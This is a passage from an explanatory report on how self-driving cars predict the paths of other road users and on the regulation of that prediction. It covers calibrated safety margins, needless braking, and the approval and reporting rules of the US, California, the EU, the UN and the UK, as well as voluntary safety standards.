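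**The car's actions must not change how others behave.** Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that this condition holds only approximately. A cautious car leaves gaps that other drivers fill, and pedestrians may step out in front of a car that slows down. The old recordings then no longer match the traffic around the car.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, propose repeating the calibration with the more cautious planner until the margin stops changing. They prove that the margin settles if the reactions are weak enough. For instance, if every 1-metre change in the margin changes the next required margin by half a metre, an initial change of 1 metre is followed by changes of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres. If it changes the next one by more than a metre, the margin may never settle. In simulations with two or three vehicles, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6%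 over other conformal methods. The proof requires consistent reactions, which an attacker may not provide.

Another option is to detect unfamiliar situations and switch to a safe backup controller, as in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024). A backup controller for a car must not simply stop it wherever it is. In Cruise's left-turn crash, the emergency response left the car in the path of the Prius.

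### When caution causes braking

A self-driving car and another car, each 1.9 metres wide, drive side by side in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide, with 1.6 metres between them. If the planner puts a margin of 1.8 metres around the other car's predicted position, the margin reaches into the self-driving car's path. The planner then has to brake or drop back, even though both cars are driving normally. In dense traffic, there may be no permitted path. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

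Better forecasts reduce the problem because they allow narrower margins. Frequent replanning also helps, since a forecast for the next half second needs a much smaller margin than one for three seconds ahead. In a separate test with a simulated robot, Lindemann and colleagues compared updating the plan at every step with following the first plan to the end. Updating lowered the robot's average score on a speed-based measure from 414 to 367, where lower is better.

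*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* notes that early self-driving cars were often so cautious that they risked being hit from behind.

Gentle early braking is less disruptive than a hard stop, but many situations on a busy street can trigger it. A hundred one-second slowdowns like the one in the cut-in example would delay a journey by only about ten seconds. But passengers would notice them, and following drivers might learn to ignore the brake lights or try to overtake. Developers therefore need to count mild slowdowns as well as hard stops, and compare both with the collisions that the extra caution prevents.

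## What rules require before deployment

Only some jurisdictions require a developer to show a regulator any of this before launching its cars there. The rules increasingly rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Rules | Approval before service? | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No | The maker's own certificate that the vehicle meets general standards | In force |
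| California | Yes | Description of a safety case, test mileage, crash and hard-braking records | In force |
| European Union | Yes | Safety management, scenario tests, track and road tests | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | Safety case and safety management | Not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers | Passed, with full start planned for 2027 |

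Neither US federal law nor California's rules require a developer to search for the traffic movements that make its predictor fail. The European and UN rules come closer because they cover critical traffic situations, but they leave much of the choice to the developer.

### US federal law

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of these standards covers how well an ADS drives or how accurately it predicts. Under federal law, a car with a steering wheel and pedals that meets these standards can therefore enter service with any predictor.

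After deployment, NHTSA can act if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. This power covers bad forecasts without needing a specific rule on forecasting, and it led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls over needless braking. But the agency usually needs crashes or complaints before it opens an investigation, and the Cruise investigation took 20 months.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives early that year, would change the rules by requiring developers to prepare a safety case explaining why their system is safe. This differs from requiring a test of the system's predictions.

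### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A company first tests its cars on public roads and then applies for a deployment permit to run a commercial service. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a first application for ordinary-sized cars to show at least 50,000 miles of testing across the conditions in which the cars will operate. The application must also describe the safety case and include crash reports and hard-braking events from the previous year.

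The clause closest to worst-case testing is in the definition of a safety case in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A developer must describe its testing, but explaining how it covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios" is optional (the description "may include" this), and the clause sets no pass mark.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why these requirements are light. The department found that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks developers to explain which standards and methods they used. They must describe how their evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". An official could therefore learn that a company had tested difficult scenes without seeing how the car performed in each one. The department can ask for more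 information and consult outside experts.

The 50,000-mile requirement can expose a very poor system, but it provides little evidence about rare prediction errors. The human drivers in the insurance institute's comparison had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed three times as often would still have a 54% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

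Once it has a permit, a company needs California DMV approval to enter a new area, raise its cars' maximum speed by more than 15 mph or add a vehicle model, among other changes. New driving software is not on the list, so a company can replace its predictor without a new application. The fault that caused Cruise's bus crash had been in its software for only ten weeks.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type-approval of the automated driving system (ADS) in fully automated vehicles. Type-approval means that a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it.

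The clause most relevant to prediction requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users. It aims to keep driving stable, without abrupt changes of speed, and to reduce risk when a critical situation may be developing, such as when a pedestrian may cross or a vehicle may cut in. In principle, this covers both late and needless braking, but the clause doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be or how the authority should look for cases where anticipation fails.

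The regulation also requires the ADS to handle reasonably foreseeable critical situations. It lists types of scenario that tests must cover, and the developer has to identify other scenarios relevant to where its cars will drive. A slight drift crafted to look like a lane change may or may not count as reasonably foreseeable. That depends on how often ordinary drivers follow such paths by accident, which nobody has measured.

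The regulation suggests an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take about eight years. A company seeking approval therefore has to make its case with simulation, track tests and crash data, and the result depends heavily on which scenarios it simulates.

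### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulation on vehicle approval, No. 185, has not yet been legally adopted, although many headlines described the regulations as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement under which the UN issues such regulations.

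The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A parallel text for countries outside the 1958 agreement also requires testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, followed by monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A guidance document from November 2026 covers how the automated driving system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations.

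The draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a March 2026 session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

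An older and narrower UN regulation, No. 157, is more specific about prediction. It covers cars that keep to their lane on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. Its guidance models a competent and careful driver facing a car that cuts in:

1. The driver treats sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres from the lane centre as normal wandering.
2. Once the other car goes beyond that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
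3. The driver starts braking 0.75 seconds later and builds up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The model gives authorities a way to judge which collisions a good driver could have avoided. It also defines the difference between wandering and cutting in, which a learned predictor has to learn from data. The modelled driver would not react to the 20-centimetre shifts in the 2022 attack, but might react to shifts of up to a metre. However, the model is a minimum standard for avoiding collisions, so a car that braked hard at every 20-centimetre drift would do well against it.

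### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform in use.

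In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026. The Act sets no technical tests, so how far authorisation will test prediction depends on the principles and the detailed rules under them.

Careful and competent drivers are a stricter benchmark than average drivers, since the average includes drunk and distracted ones. But the comparison can still hide a specific weakness. A car might crash far less often than careful drivers overall but do worse when a motorcyclist approaches from behind.

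### Two voluntary standards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Older functional-safety methods are used to find malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software crash. In Cruise's left-turn crash, the ADS apparently worked as built but predicted the wrong path. ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the situation that exposes it a triggering condition.

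The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A vehicle towed at an angle was presumably an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo before December 2023 and a known one afterwards. An adversarial search is one way to find unknown hazardous scenarios, though the standard doesn't require one.

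UL 4600 is a standard that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. Its principal author was Phil Koopman, who commented on the Cruise crash. The standard has a section on prediction and long lists of hazards and mistakes that a developer should consider, and the developer has to justify leaving any out. It doesn't set a maximum prediction error or a minimum number of test miles, so two companies could run very different tests and both follow it.

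Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they still influence regulation. California's rules use the phrase "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios," which closely follows the scheme in ISO 21448. The rules also require a safety case to address relevant standards and best practices, but do not name a standard that every company must follow.

### Tests for false braking

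NHTSA's standard for automatic emergency braking limits false activation. The current text is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The standard applies to most light vehicles built from 1 September 2029, and its stated purpose is to prevent crashes in which human drivers brake too little or not at all.

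In the false-activation test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. The car can cross the plate safely, but the plate can produce a strong radar reflection. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking. The Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal also included a "pass-through" test, in which the car drives between parked vehicles.

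These tests check whether the car mistakes something harmless and stationary for an obstacle, so they can't show whether it would brake for a car drifting in the next lane. In the standard's tests with a moving vehicle ahead, that vehicle stays in the same lane and within 0.3 metres of a straight path.

In a similar test in the EU regulation, an automated car must not brake at more than 5 m/s² for something it can drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. This test also mainly measures perception. There is no counterpart in which another road user's movement looks threatening but leads to no conflict.

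### California's reports of hard braking

California's new rules do require reports of hard braking, but only during testing and in applications for certain permits. The California DMV defines a reportable event by four conditions:

- The ADS brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
- The car slows by at least 3 m/s.
- The car is driving itself on a public road.
- The posted speed limit is at least 35 mph.

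The reporting requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect the day they were finalised. Monthly reports give the time and place of each event, the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and closing speed, and the car's loss of speed and maximum deceleration. The trigger can be listed as "no recognized object", which would suggest a cause other than an ordinary forecast error about a visible road user.

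These details allow a rough check for overreaction. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary object 40 metres ahead, it can stop in that distance by braking at 10²/(2 × 40) = 1.25 m/s². Reported braking of 6 m/s² would need an explanation. The ADS may have predicted that the object would move closer, or its planner may have braked too hard.

The rule doesn't require information on what the ADS forecast, what the other road user did next, whether anyone was following closely, or whether the triggering object was ahead, beside or behind. The object's position was the central issue in several of the Cruise and Zoox crashes. The department would have to request vehicle data to decide whether an individual stop was needless.

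The definition would exclude some important stops. Cruise's car stopped partway through its left turn in a 25 mph zone. In the 2022 simulation of a fake lane change, Apollo's braking limits would have allowed deceleration above 5 m/s² for at most about a quarter of a second before the false forecast ended.

The California DMV rules require companies with a deployment permit to report regularly on that service's collisions, immobilised vehicles, system failures and mileage, but contain no section on braking events. The department can still ask about particular incidents, but routine braking data stop when a service leaves testing, which may be when it is growing fastest. The mileage reports are an improvement, because Waymo had been the only robotaxi company to publish its driverless mileage.

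Late braking may be harder to detect than needless braking. The California DMV has dropped its old disengagement reports, which covered every time a car left automated mode, because it found that they gave little insight into safety. Companies now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, which the DMV describes as a malfunction or degradation. If a test driver brakes because the ADS has failed to predict a cut-in, the event might appear in none of the routine reports, provided that nobody crashed, the ADS itself did not brake and the software worked as designed.

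### Deliberate interference

Cybersecurity rules cover only some of the attacks that researchers have tried. The California DMV requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards against "cyber-attacks, unauthorized intrusions, or false vehicle control commands". This would clearly cover an attacker who broke into a map server, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but a driver who followed a crafted path would not have entered any computer system.

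California's safety case also has a heading for misuse, but its examples concern passengers and other users of the vehicle. A developer could discuss hostile drivers under general hazards, but the rules don't specifically require it. Koopman's standard and ISO 21448 suit the problem better, since both cover how ordinary or foreseeable behaviour can defeat a system that has no fault in the usual sense.

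### Testing in advance or acting on road evidence

Approval before deployment and worst-case testing have largely the same justification. When faults are found on the road, people outside the car bear much of the risk, and every car in a fleet may share the same fault.

Road evidence has the advantage of including situations nobody thought to test. A fixed list of scenarios would probably have left out the pickup towed at an angle in Phoenix. Developers might also tune their systems to the list, and detailed tests can become outdated as designs change. Waymo and Zoox corrected some prediction faults within weeks, faster than a regulator could normally write a rule. The California department's reluctance to prescribe one standard reflects some of these concerns.

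This is a good reason to keep recalls and reporting, but a weaker reason to wait until each company has its own crash. NHTSA began investigating crashes between Cruise's cars and people approaching from behind 16 months before Zoox had a similar crash in San Francisco. During that time, no federal rule required Zoox to show how its cars handled that situation. A test based on a known crash doesn't require agreement on every possible movement, and other developers could run it in simulation before their cars met the same situation on the road.

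### What a regulator could add

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate them. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, in which independent assessors would examine participants' safety processes. Either measure could reveal problems earlier, but reviewers would still need a reason to ask about prediction in particular.

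Researchers have suggested more specific tests, mostly to developers. A regulator could require the adversarial tests that Zhang and colleagues recommend, with the permitted movements fixed beforehand. It could also require a test in which other traffic responds to the car, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends.

To test for needless braking, an authority could extend Wan and colleagues' search for harmless roadside objects that make a planner stop. A version for moving traffic would require a car to stay below a stated deceleration while a neighbouring vehicle wanders within its own lane. The 0.375-metre limit in UN Regulation 157 would be a reasonable starting point for how far that vehicle wanders.
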